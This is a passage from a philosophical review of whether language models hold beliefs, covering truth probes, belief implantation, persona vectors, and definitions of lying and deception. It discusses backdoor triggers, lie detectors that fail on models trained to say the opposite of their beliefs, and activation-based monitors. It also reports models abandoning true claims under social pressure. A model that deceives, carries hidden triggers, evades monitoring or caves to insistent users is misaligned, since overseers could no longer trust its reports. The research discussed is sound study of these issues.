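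Levinstein and Herrmann found a similar problem with probes that do learn from labelled examples. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained such probes on 6,084 statements about subjects such as cities, animals and inventions, and the probes did well on subjects they had not seen. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt them for LLaMA 30b and tested them on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Most did worse than guessing. A probe that ignores the word "not" would get every negated statement wrong, so the result suggests that the probes were reacting to "earth", "orbit" and "sun" appearing together. Accuracy on negated facts remained poor even after they added 550 negated statements about companies to the training data.

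More examples of negation might solve this particular problem, but Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that coherence alone can never pick out truth. Take the property of being both true and commonly believed. For any statement x, with C(x) meaning that people commonly believe it, the probabilities still add up correctly:

Pr(x and C(x)) + Pr(not-x or not-C(x)) = 1

A probe that detected this property would therefore look just as coherent as one that detected truth. In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal extend Burns and colleagues' method to check whether a model's states stay consistent when researchers reverse the polarity of statements, but this still tests for consistency.

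These failures show that a probe can pass one test while detecting something other than belief, but they don't show that LLaMA 30b had no beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein proposed their four conditions partly in response to these failures.

### A test of all four conditions

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested the four conditions together. They trained linear probes on the residual stream, which is the list of numbers that every layer reads and updates, and on the outputs of single attention heads, which move information between tokens.

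Large models did well on accuracy, because their activations clearly distinguished true statements from false ones. They also did well on use, because their behaviour reliably changed when the researchers pushed activations along the direction a probe had found. Coherence was only moderate. On uniformity, probes trained on varied data found directions that marked truth consistently across subjects, with particularly encouraging results for single attention heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have propositional attitudes on some standard accounts of belief, such as minimal functionalism, which roughly identifies a belief by its basic causal role.

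This is much better evidence than a high accuracy score, because the states that distinguish truths from falsehoods also affect what the models do. The moderate result for coherence matters too, since the earlier probes failed on coherence. The models' beliefs may be only partly consistent, as people's are, or the probes may still pick up some of the wording. These results don't settle whether the states track truth or common opinion, since a state that tracked common opinion could largely meet all four conditions.

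### Facts that developers implant

When researchers retrain a model to implant a belief, they know which belief they were trying to produce. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum and colleagues (2025) measured in three ways how deeply models believe implanted facts. They checked whether a model applied the fact to related questions, including rough numerical estimates that depend on it only through several steps of reasoning. They also checked whether the model stuck to the fact when challenged or asked to examine its own answer. Finally, they used linear probes to test whether the model's activations represented the fact in the same way as facts it had learned ordinarily.

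Training a model on many synthetic documents that treated a new fact as true often implanted the fact deeply, and the model then used it much as it used its ordinary knowledge. Stating the fact in the prompt did not implant it deeply, and neither did directly editing the weights that seemed to store the old fact. Training on synthetic documents worked less well for facts that contradict basic knowledge about the world. Those beliefs were brittle, and probes could distinguish them from genuine knowledge.

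The results support treating belief as a matter of degree. They also help explain why the edited model that placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome was an uncertain case, since a model can repeat a fact, and even give some advice based on it, without having connected it to its other knowledge. The third measure is harder to interpret. If a probe distinguishes an implanted fact from ordinary knowledge, the model may not believe the fact, or may believe it but store it differently, so a failure of uniformity does not by itself rule out belief. To decide between these explanations, we need to look at what the state does.

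### Translating activations into text

A truth probe shows only how a model marks a statement we have already chosen. To build Chalmers's thought log, we would have to find out which propositions the model was considering. Researchers have therefore tried to translate activations directly into words. An early method takes activations from earlier layers and applies the model's final step, which turns activations into token probabilities. According to *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, this can sometimes reveal the important words or concepts that those activations capture or promote.

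A list of words such as "Australia", "capital" and "Sydney" identifies a topic but not a proposition. The same words could appear when a model judges that Sydney is the capital, when it judges that Sydney isn't, or when it notes that the user thinks Sydney is the capital.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) developed a more flexible tool, a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary English. It could recover information that developers had added to the other model by retraining it, such as biographical facts, even when the text that model was processing didn't mention that information.

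This is some evidence that the tool can read more than topics, since a biographical fact connects a particular person to a particular detail. It also helps with another problem. If the translating model reports that some activations mean that Canberra is the capital of Australia, it may have detected only the topic and filled in the rest from its own training, which it can't do with a fact it never learned.

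But recovering a fact does not show that the tool can identify attitudes. A stricter test would use activations from texts on the same topic in which the model accepts a claim, rejects it, supposes it for the sake of argument, or attributes it to someone else. If the tool gives the same report for all four, it is detecting the topic or, at most, the proposition. If it distinguishes them, researchers still need to change the activations to see whether the report predicts what the model does.

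Jack Lindsey, in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has been difficult, but that translating activations into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already bases monitors of its models on such tools, though its researchers don't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A tool that identifies only topics can still be useful for monitoring, because a model that is thinking about hiding a file deserves attention whatever its exact attitude. Showing that the model lied would also require identifying that attitude.

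### The circularity objection

Researchers test a probe's accuracy on statements they expect the model to believe, but they want to use the probe to find out what the model believes. If the probe's result for a statement differs from what they expected, they can conclude that the probe is wrong or that the model has an unusual belief. If they always conclude that the probe is wrong and adjust it, they will end up with a probe that matches their own opinions.

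Herrmann and Levinstein compare accuracy to the principle of charity. Someone interpreting an unknown language starts with simple matters, such as whether it is raining, and leaves monetary policy for later. Researchers can likewise start with facts that a capable model almost certainly knows, then use the probe on harder questions. The first thermometers raised a similar problem, since nobody yet had a reliable thermometer to check that water always freezes at the same temperature. People assumed that it did, and the assumption gained support as different thermometers agreed with one another and with other evidence.

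The other conditions can provide such evidence. We can test coherence without knowing what is true or what the model believes. For example, the probabilities that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even and that it is odd should add up to 1, although nobody knows which it is. We can also test use without relying on the researcher's labels, by changing the state and seeing what happens.

*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) reports evidence that training on the labels could not have guaranteed. The researchers trained probes to predict whether statements were correct, then applied them while models answered questions. The probes could not tell the models' right answers from their wrong ones, but they were much better at predicting which answers a model would retract. Models tended to retract answers that the probes marked as false and keep those marked as true. When the researchers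 steered a model's activations towards treating an answer as correct, the model became less likely to retract that answer.

If the probes had learned only the researchers' labels, they should have predicted correctness well, and there would be no reason to expect them to predict retractions. They more likely detected something about how the models regarded their own answers, including the wrong ones. The result also shows the danger of applying accuracy too strictly, since a researcher who checked only whether the probes identified correct answers would have discarded probes that were detecting something quite like belief.

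The reply to the objection therefore works well if accuracy is only a starting point. But the probes could still be measuring something slightly different from belief, such as how familiar an answer is to the model, which might also affect whether the model retracts the answer.

### Internal states and the five cases

If a model that answers "Canberra" in a plain conversation meets the four conditions, it should also have a state that marks "Canberra is the capital of Australia" as true, marks the German translation as true, and marks the negation as false. If researchers change the state so that it favours Sydney, the model should also address letters to the Australian parliament in Sydney and book flights there. That would show that many of the model's answers depend on a single state, unlike the answers of Block's machine.

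Researchers can check the state at the moment the model gives in to the insistent user. In log A it should still favour Canberra, and in log B it should favour Sydney. A belief can change during a conversation, so a change in the state wouldn't show that the model never believed its first answer. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how stable a model's beliefs must be over time. But *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) found that even when a model gives the same answer every time, mild interference from the context can make it abandon that answer. Answers held up better when the model also answered related questions consistently. We should therefore be more willing to say that the model believed Canberra was the capital if it also knew where the parliament sits and why Australians built a new city for it.

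A probe's reading is hard to interpret when the model plays the boastful tour guide. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight probes on 8,916 responses from three models playing characters who reject established facts, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the probes failed, particularly at separating correct from incorrect answers that a model had given in the same role. So if a probe marks the guide's "Sydney" as true, the probe may only be following the guide's point of view. To show that the model still believes the capital is Canberra, researchers would need to find a state that still favours Canberra while the model plays the guide, and show that the model uses that state, for instance to make sure the guide answers incorrectly.

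Researchers can apply Slocum and colleagues' measures to the retrained model by testing whether it places the parliament in Sydney, estimates the capital's population in the millions, and keeps to its answer when asked to check it for mistakes. The new belief that Sydney is the capital may well be deep, since the developer used thousands of invented documents. It is less clear whether the belief contradicts enough of the model's other knowledge to be brittle. Researchers could also check whether any state that still favours Canberra affects what the model does. If none does, there seems little reason to say the old belief survives.

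In the trigger-word case, a probe might show that the model still represents Canberra as the capital while it answers "Sydney". That alone would be weak evidence, since Cooney (2026) found in *Did you lie?* that activation probes do much worse on models trained to say the opposite of what they believe. A better test would be to change the internal state so that it represents Melbourne as the capital. If the model then answers "Melbourne" to ordinary questions but still answers "Sydney" when the prompt contains "marigold", the triggered answer doesn't depend on what the model believes about the capital. If "marigold" itself changes the state to represent Sydney as the capital, the word has probably changed the belief.

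## Which entity holds the belief

The word "marigold" can change a belief only if the same believer exists before and after the word appears. With people, we rarely have to ask whether the believer is the same, because each person has one body, one set of memories and usually one character. But a company that runs a language model uses the same weights for many conversations at once, spreads a single conversation over several computers, and lets users ask for almost any character. Anyone who says that "the model" contradicted itself is therefore assuming that the conflicting outputs came from the same believer.

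### The candidates

Beckmann and Butlin call this the individuation problem in *Where is the Mind?* (2026). They note that it arises even for someone who regards a model's mental states as a useful fiction. The table lists the main candidates.

| Candidate | What it is | Two outputs belong to the same one if |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The function defined by an architecture and a set of weights | the same weights produced both |
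| Physical instance | A piece of hardware running the model for some period | the same hardware produced both in that period |
| Virtual instance | The model as it runs on one conversation, on whatever hardware | the same weights produced both in the same conversation |
| Thread | A series of processing steps, each of which takes over the conversation from the one before | both occur in the same conversation, even if the company switched models in between |
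| Instance-persona | The part of a virtual instance during which one persona is active | the same virtual instance produced both, and the persona did not change |
| Model-persona | The mechanisms in a model that produce its behaviour when one persona is active | the same weights produced both with the same persona active, in any conversation |

Beckmann and Butlin use "persona" for a stable profile of beliefs, values and traits that a model can return to, such as the helpful assistant that developers train it to be. They use "role" for a more superficial character that a model can play on request, such as Charles Darwin.

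The physical instance is the easiest to rule out. One processor can handle several conversations in parallel, and successive messages in one conversation may go to processors in New York, Texas and California. A single processor would therefore process fragments of many people's conversations and perhaps no complete one.

### A performer who believes nothing

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, distinguish a simulator from the characters it plays. The simulator is the base model together with the software that samples its outputs and presents them to users. In their view, it has no beliefs or goals, though its characters can appear to have them. The simulator answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France because a knowledgeable assistant would say that. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, gives a related account based on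 make-believe.

Shanahan and colleagues' best illustration is a game of 20 questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks some yes-or-no questions, then gives up and asks what the object was. The chatbot names something that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well, so no object was fixed at the start. Shanahan and colleagues think the chatbot's character is unsettled in the same way. At each point, the simulator maintains a range of characters that fit the conversation so far.

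The same test can also support attributing a belief. If a user regenerates the answer about Australia a hundred times and always gets "Canberra", then the possible characters agree about the capital, even if they differ in other respects. Shanahan and colleagues also acknowledge that a chatbot could commit to an object by recording it in a hidden monologue. Models that reason in writing before they answer can do this.

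A more serious difficulty is that role-play usually involves a player who has beliefs. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) imagine Roberta and Callum playing Dungeons and Dragons as a ruthless queen and a subservient bard. We could predict the game by attributing beliefs to both players and both characters, but the players' beliefs are enough. They also explain what happens when Callum stops the game to complain that Roberta has broken the rules. So we don't need to say that the queen believes anything.

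Keeling and Street argue that a chatbot has no equivalent of Roberta. Outside conversations, they say, a trained model's output often makes no psychological sense, so only the character's beliefs help us predict a conversation. They contrast this character with Wilson, the volleyball that a castaway befriends in the film *Cast Away*. Two people who guessed separately what Wilson was thinking would have no reason to agree, but they could settle a disagreement about whether a chatbot will refuse a request by making the request.

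Shanahan and colleagues could reply that behaving predictably, as if one had beliefs, is not the same as having them. Keeling and Street's argument does depend on interpretationism, which they assume without defending. But if they are right about the assistant, their own example counts against the boastful tour guide having beliefs. Like the queen, the guide doesn't need beliefs of its own, because the assistant's beliefs and its wish to play the part are enough to explain the guide's lines. They also explain why the assistant would answer "Canberra" if the user said, "Seriously, though, which is it?"

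### One believer per conversation

Chalmers argues that when we talk to a language model, we are talking to a thread, a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. A thread is a chain of instances, each the successor of the one before. In a passage that Congdon quotes, Chalmers defines one instance as the successor of another if it receives the other's conversational history as its context. He rejects the view that we are talking to the model itself because the model is an abstract object, does not change during a conversation, and behaves too differently in different contexts. He claims only that threads have quasi-beliefs.

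Running on machines in several places doesn't make a thread unreal. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* repeats Chalmers's comparison of a thread to an Amazon shopping cart, which also depends on hardware around the world.

Goldstein and Lederman reach a similar view from interpretationism. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Goldstein and Lederman look for the entity whose behavior we can predict well by attributing to it a coherent and fairly simple set of beliefs and desires, without dividing the system too finely. They choose instances because a model as a whole fails this test. An instance tends to be helpful, honest and harmless, and also pursues goals that its prompt specifies.

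The philosopher Jonathan Birch objects that nothing persists through a conversation except the transcript. He argues that each step is a separate event, perhaps in a different data centre, so the impression of a single conversation partner is an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the steps share much more than a transcript. As a model processes each token, it stores lists of numbers that it reuses for later tokens. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and stores 8 sets of these numbers per layer for each token, so by the 101st token it can draw on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 links to earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers.

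Some of this stored information resembles an intention. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a feature for "rabbit" was active before the new line began, and it influenced the words that led up to the rhyme. If the conversation moves to another server, the same model can rebuild almost exactly the same states from the transcript. A different model would have to build its own states, so if it took over after "His hunger", it might end the line with "habit" instead. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that switching models probably replaces one mind with another, so they prefer virtual instances to threads.

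Suppose a conversation starts with an ordinary model, which gives Canberra as Australia's capital, and the company then switches to the model retrained on invented reports, which gives Sydney. On the thread view, one believer has changed its mind for no reason. It seems better to say that two believers disagree, since different weights explain the two answers. Chalmers's view works better for beliefs about what the user has said, such as their name or the timetable they pasted in, because both models have the same transcript. But coherent text is weak evidence that a believer has persisted. Congdon expects that a conversation would stay coherent even if models from two companies alternated tokens.

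### When the character changes

Attributing beliefs to a whole conversation becomes harder if the assistant turns into someone else partway through. Chalmers reports receiving many emails from people who think a new entity, which he calls "Aura", has emerged from their long conversations with a chatbot. Beckmann and Butlin argue that researchers can now detect such changes inside a model.

The evidence begins with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model malicious in unrelated conversations. Researchers traced this to persona vectors, directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. Adding the "evil" vector to the activations makes the model malicious, and subtracting it suppresses the malice.

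In another study, Christina Lu and colleagues had three models play 275 roles and recorded their average activations in each. Between 4 and 19 dimensions, out of thousands, captured 70% of the variation. The most important dimension ran from assistant-like roles such as teacher and librarian to roles such as ghost and demon. As one model talked about its own experience, its activations drifted away from the assistant end and it began to behave like Aura. The behaviour disappeared when the researchers kept the activations near the assistant end.

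Beckmann and Butlin then edited the activations that a model had stored during its own earlier turns in an Aura conversation, leaving the transcript unchanged. They asked it ten times who it was. It always called itself a "ghost in the machine" without the edit and a language model with it. The experiment is preliminary, but it suggests that a persona persists partly through these stored activations.

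On the instance-persona view, a new believer replaces the old one when the assistant becomes Aura. This gives each believer a coherent character, but the new one starts with access to everything the old one had stored. Beckmann and Butlin compare this to Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose personality changed after an iron rod went through his head. People usually say that Gage was still the same man, with a different character. A defender of the view can answer that Gage kept his body and a conversation has nothing comparable to a body.

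This answer is more convincing for values than for facts. Becoming Aura may change the model's preferences and how it describes itself, but it need not change which city it takes to be Australia's capital. If the same stored states guide its travel advice before and after the change, it seems unnecessary to say that a different entity now holds the belief that Canberra is the capital.

The model-persona view counts the assistant as one believer across all its conversations. Beckmann and Butlin consider two users who credibly tell the same persona incompatible things about an event after its training ended. The persona then believes p in one conversation and not-p in the other. They reply that its mind has branches, and that branches with different beliefs are no stranger than a person who believes different things at different times. But a person's later beliefs usually replace the earlier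 ones, whereas one branch's beliefs never replace another's. We would still have to specify the conversation to say what the assistant believes about the event, so we would still be relying on instances.

The view also requires personas to have clear boundaries, because otherwise we couldn't tell when the same one had returned. The evidence for such boundaries is still limited and covers only a few personas.

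### Beliefs beneath the characters

A model might also have beliefs of its own that stay the same whichever character is speaking. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a range of views about how the model relates to the assistant. At one extreme, the model is a "shoggoth", an alien creature that wears the assistant as a mask and has its own goals. At the other, it is like an operating system that runs the assistant as a simulation and has no goals of its own. In between, a simple mechanism might select characters in a way that serves some goal, such as keeping users engaged, even if no character has that goal.

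A model could have beliefs beneath its characters without being a shoggoth. It would need states that keep representing Canberra as the capital and that help produce what every character says, as an actor's own knowledge does. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) looked for such states. They had models play ten historical figures and five typical people of various eras, and used truth probes on false claims that the character would have believed. For Darwin, one claim was that light waves travel through a substance called the luminiferous aether.

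Prompting alone made Llama 3.3 70B answer every question about its identity in character, but its probe readings changed little. The researchers also compared three kinds of training. They scaled the probe readings so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1.

| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Rise in probe reading for false claims | Defended them when challenged | Reasoned from them |
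|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Deeper training on the character's outlook | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Training that caused emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row uses different claims, including denials of historical atrocities, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. Still, ordinary role-play seems to leave a model's representation of the facts mostly intact. It does have some effect, because the probes' scores dropped less for falsehoods a character would have believed than for other falsehoods on the same topics.

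Another of Beckmann and Butlin's preliminary experiments suggests that a model's persona is not active while the model processes the user's messages. Sturgeon and colleagues had put their test statements in the user's messages, so their probes might have missed the Darwin persona because it was inactive. However, their results did not change significantly when they used a scoring method that places the statements in the model's own turn.

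It is less clear that the weights hold these stable beliefs. The beliefs may instead belong to the assistant, which could be playing Darwin as Roberta plays the queen. To find out, we would need to change the persona while keeping the weights fixed. The training in the table changes both, but researchers can also bring out a malicious persona through conversation alone. If probes still marked Canberra as the capital in that persona and in Aura, and the model still used the state the probes detect, it would make sense to attribute the belief to the model. Beckmann and Butlin cite some contrary evidence from Lampinen and colleagues, who found that a direction that marks claims as true or false varied with the persona.

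Keeling and Street would object that a model without a unified psychology can't have beliefs, even if its characters share some internal states. One reply is that, to count as beliefs, the shared states need only explain what the characters say and do, and that a model could have factual beliefs without having stable desires. But if those states guided behavior only through some character, we could equally regard them as a store of information that all the characters use.

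### Copies that share a stretch of reasoning

Smolin and Wilder measured how much of an apparent belief belongs to the model and how much to an instance. They gave Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 cases from three domains and asked each model to reason about a probability, such as the chance that a certain player in a game of Werewolf was the werewolf. For each case, they generated five separate stretches of reasoning, ran several copies of the model from the end of each, and asked every copy for a probability, which gave 25 answers per case.

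Copies that continued from the same reasoning gave more similar answers than those that continued from different reasoning about the same case. The shared reasoning typically explained about half the variance in answers. Suppose copies continuing from one piece of reasoning average 0.3, copies continuing from another average 0.5, and each answer falls 0.1 above or below its group's average. The variance between groups and the variance within them are then both 0.01, so the shared reasoning explains half the total.

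Smolin and Wilder also tested whether answers given after one stretch could predict decisions made after another. The answers usually predicted those decisions to some extent, but they predicted decisions made after the same stretch better, sometimes much better. An observer who wants to predict a particular conversation therefore does best to attribute a credence to the instance. An observer who hasn't seen that instance's reasoning can still learn something from other instances of the model.

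These cases were uncertain and required reasoning. We expect instances to vary much less on the capital of Australia, which the model learned in training. About half the variance also remained among copies with identical reasoning. Either an instance reports a single credence imprecisely, or it has no exact credence until it produces a number, like the chatbot that had no object in mind.

### Beliefs under pressure

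If an instance has beliefs, we can ask how firmly it holds them. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, define a core belief as one that other beliefs and inferences depend on, so giving it up would have wide consequences. They expect a believer to protect such a belief even without an answer to an argument against it. They tested five candidates: that Madrid is the capital of Spain, that people landed on the Moon, that evolution is true, that the Earth is round, and that 2 + 2 = 4.

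Each conversation began with a false statement, which the model rejected. The researchers then chose each challenge based on the model's last reply. They might say that friends should trust each other, argue that a model trained on text can't really know anything, or use one of the model's earlier concessions against it. They offered no evidence about the statement itself, and stopped when the model accepted it or suspended judgement.

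The researchers tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors in February 2026, and found conversations in which models abandoned or suspended these commitments. Gemini and DeepSeek Reasoner accepted the false claim that Barcelona is the capital of Spain after the researchers appealed to friendship. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek Chat defended 2 + 2 = 4 and then withdrew the claim. Some of the newer models resisted longer and rejected arguments that had worked on the older ones.

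Sokol and colleagues take this as evidence that the five commitments were not core beliefs under these conditions, though not that the models have no core beliefs. Their examples show that such conversations are possible, but not how common they are. Counting suspended judgement as giving in also sets a high standard for core belief. A philosophy student may agree in a seminar that nobody can be certain the Earth is round, and still act as if it is when planning a trip. It would help to ask a model that has just accepted that Barcelona is Spain's capital to address a letter to the Spanish government, to see whether it acts on that claim.

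The result also concerns single conversations. A model that stops answering "Madrid" in one conversation may well give that answer again in the next, since its weights haven't changed. So the instance may have lost a belief without the model losing one.

### Canberra in one conversation, Sydney in another

Suppose an assistant says in one conversation that Australia's capital is Canberra, and addresses a letter to parliament there. In another conversation, the user pastes in a convincing but fake government notice that the capital has just moved to Sydney, and the same model says "Sydney" and addresses the letter there. If the believer is the virtual instance, there are two coherent believers, but if it is the model, there seems to be one believer with contradictory beliefs.

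But a single believer can respond differently to different evidence. Suppose the model starts with a credence of 0.01 that the capital is now Sydney and 0.99 that it is still Canberra. Suppose also that it gives such a notice a probability of 0.9 if the capital has moved and 0.005 if it hasn't. By Bayes' rule, its credence in Sydney after reading the notice should be:

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.005) ≈ 0.65

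Its credence in Canberra is therefore 0.99 in the first conversation and 0.35 in the second, and one set of starting credences explains both. A model is incoherent across conversations only if no such set explains its answers. The insistent user is a better example of incoherence. For the user's insistence to justify as large a shift as the notice did, it would have to be 180 times as likely if Sydney were the capital as if Canberra were. That is hard to accept when so many people mistakenly think Sydney is the capital.

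If the second conversation is with the boastful tour guide instead, we can say that one believer is playing two parts. Evidence that role-play leaves probe readings mostly unchanged supports this, whether the believer is the model or the assistant.

The choice of believer also affects what counts as a change of mind. The table assumes that every answer expresses a belief.

| Believer | "Canberra" in one conversation, "Sydney" in another | "Canberra" and later "Sydney" in one conversation |
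|---|---|---|
| Model | One believer, possibly incoherent | No change of mind, because the weights stay the same |
| Virtual instance | Two believers, possibly both coherent | One believer changes its mind |
| Thread | Two believers, possibly both coherent | One believer changes its mind, even if the company switched models |
| Instance-persona | Two believers, possibly both coherent | One believer changes its mind, unless the persona changed |
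| Model-persona | One believer with two branches, if the persona is the same | One branch changes its mind, unless the persona changed |

Strictly speaking, a model can't change its mind, because new weights make it a different model. Someone who says that the retrained model used to believe the capital was Canberra must mean something that survives retraining, such as the assistant persona. For most purposes, the virtual instance seems the best choice for the holder of a belief, since it can learn things during a conversation and act on them. The model is a better choice when we want to explain why the answer is the same across thousands of separate conversations.

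The trigger word "marigold" changes the instance's answer partway through a conversation. Researchers have trained models in which a trigger word brings out a malicious persona, and on the instance-persona view such a word replaces one believer with another. "Marigold" changes only one answer and leaves the assistant's values and other opinions intact, so if it changes a belief at all, the same believer holds the new one.

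## Lying, deception and honesty under each theory

Once we know which entity would hold a belief, we can ask whether that entity lied. The instance that gave in to an insistent user and said that Sydney is the capital of Australia may have lied, made a mistake, or done neither. The answer depends on how we interpret the instance and what we mean by lying.

### What each word requires

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if the speaker believes it. In their example, a football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time about whether a player is offside. If the linesmen are wrong and the referee repeats their mistake, the referee's call is honest but not truthful. Philosophers who write about lying often use "truthful" for what Friedl and colleagues call "honest".

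According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the most widely accepted definition of lying has four parts. A liar makes a statement, believes it is false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. The statement doesn't have to be false. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner lies to mislead his guards when he says that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, even though the comrade turns out to be there.

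Some philosophers think a liar need not intend to deceive anyone. Thomas Carson imagines a student who has cheated in an exam and tells the dean that he didn't. The student doesn't care whether the dean believes him, because he knows the dean punishes only students who confess. If this is a lie, it is one because the student asserts something he believes is false. Don Fallis and Andreas Stokke define lying this way.

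On the traditional definition, to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief that you know or believe to be false. Deception has to succeed, but it doesn't require a lie. Suppose John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She replies, correctly, that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. But she had a date with him the night before. If John concludes that she hasn't seen Valentino, she has deceived him with a true statement.

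In *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt uses "bullshit" as a technical term for what people say without caring whether it is true. Bullshitters say whatever suits their purpose, and it may happen to be correct. Liars, by contrast, must think they know the truth, Frankfurt argues, since they are trying to lead other people away from it.

| | What the speaker says | What the speaker believes | What the speaker intends | What the audience comes to believe |
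|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful answer | Something true | Anything | Anything | Anything |
| Honest answer | Asserts p | p | Anything | Anything |
| Lie (traditional definition) | States p | Not-p | That the audience believe p | Anything |
| Lie (assertion definition) | Asserts p | Not-p | Anything | Anything |
| Deception | Anything, or nothing | Not-p | That the audience believe p | p, which is false |
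| Bullshit | p, as if sincerely | Anything | To pass as someone who is trying to report the facts | Anything |

Frankfurt's account suggests testing how a speaker's answers change when we change what the speaker takes to be true and keep everything else the same. An honest speaker's answers would change to match the new belief, a determined liar's would change to contradict it, and a bullshitter's would stay the same. Researchers can try this with a model by changing the documents in its prompt or by editing its activations.

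Frankfurt's bullshitter intends to hide a lack of interest in the truth. Calling a model a bullshitter therefore assumes that it has intentions, although, unlike calling it a liar, it doesn't require a belief about the matter in question. A model with no intentions is not a bullshitter in this sense, because it is indifferent to truth only in the way that a roulette wheel is.

### Whether models assert anything

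Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that an entity can make assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing things and the agents it interacts with can sanction it. They include the second requirement because assertion is a social practice with norms. A model that has only been pretrained fails the first requirement. A model fine-tuned to give correct answers may meet it, but Butlin and Viebahn think that such a model still fails the second. People can nevertheless make assertions through a model, as a shop might do when its chatbot tells customers the opening hours.

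The requirement about sanctions is plausible if we want to know who is responsible for a false statement. It matters less for honesty, because someone who accepts the requirement can still ask whether what a model tells people matches what it believes, which is usually what users want to know.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye go further and deny that a model's outputs say anything. If they are right, a model can be neither honest nor dishonest. Suppose a model writes, "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." Either woman could be wearing the glasses, and either could own them. A human writer's intention would determine which reading is correct, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a model has no such intention. They allow that intentions can be implicit, though, so we could look for one in a model. If the same internal state leads the model to write the sentence and to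 answer "Sita" when we ask who was wearing the glasses, that state is a good candidate for the intention.

Stokke's account of assertion sets a less demanding standard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks that to assert something is to say it and thereby propose that everyone in the conversation accept it for the purposes of that conversation. To test whether a model's sentences work this way, we can check whether, after saying that Sydney is Australia's capital, it recommends hotels in Sydney to a user who wants to stay near parliament, and whether it corrects a user who then writes as if the capital were Canberra.

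This standard is a little too easy to meet, because people can also accept something as part of a game. If a user asks a model to play a boastful tour guide, both may accept within the game that Sydney is the capital, but neither is asserting it. To assert something, a model must put it forward as true outside any shared pretence.

It can be hard to tell whether a model is pretending. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, discuss a prompt from MASK, a benchmark meant to measure how readily models lie. The prompt casts the model as a secret service agent covering up a security breach, and the president asks whether some documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that they were, but it also described the agent's posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. When Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would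 expect such prompts in real use, the larger and newer models judged most of them unconvincing. If Gemini took the request as a writing exercise, it asserted nothing about the documents, and scoring its answer as a lie was a mistake.

### Defining deception by behaviour

Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed a definition of deception in 2023 that refers only to how agents behave. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, set it out for a signaller S, a target T and a proposition φ:

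- An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that φ is false.
- An agent intentionally causes an outcome if it chose its policy for the sake of that outcome. If the outcome were certain to happen anyway, the agent would be willing to choose a different policy.
- S deceives T about φ if S intentionally causes T's decision, T believes φ, φ is false, and S does not believe φ.

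A game between S and T illustrates the definition. S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. S knows which it is, but T sees only whether S defends or retreats. T wants to attack only if S is weak. S gets 2 points if T doesn't attack, and 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak. S's best policy is always to defend, and T's is to attack only if S retreats.

A weak S gets 2 points by defending but only 1 by retreating, because T would attack if S retreated. If T were certain not to attack, a weak S would retreat and get 3 points. So S defends to prevent the attack, and therefore intentionally causes T's decision not to attack. T acts as though S were strong, and would have attacked if it had seen that S was weak, so T falsely believes that S is strong.

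The remaining condition is that S does not believe it is strong. Oddly, S meets this condition because the test credits it with no belief about its strength. S defends whether it is strong or weak, so its behaviour in the game doesn't depend on its strength. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, explain that on Ward and colleagues' account, we can't identify an agent's belief from its behaviour in such a case. We can detect S's knowledge of its strength only when we test its intention. If T were certain not to attack, S would defend when strong and retreat when weak, which it could do only if it could tell whether it was strong.

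Starace and colleagues' version of the definition for algorithms requires that a deceptive algorithm's behaviour "would differ" if φ were true. Read strictly, this means S would not count as deceptive, since it would also have defended if it had been strong. A successful deceiver often acts just as an honest agent would if the false claim were true, so we have to look for evidence of its belief in situations where it has nothing to gain from the deception.

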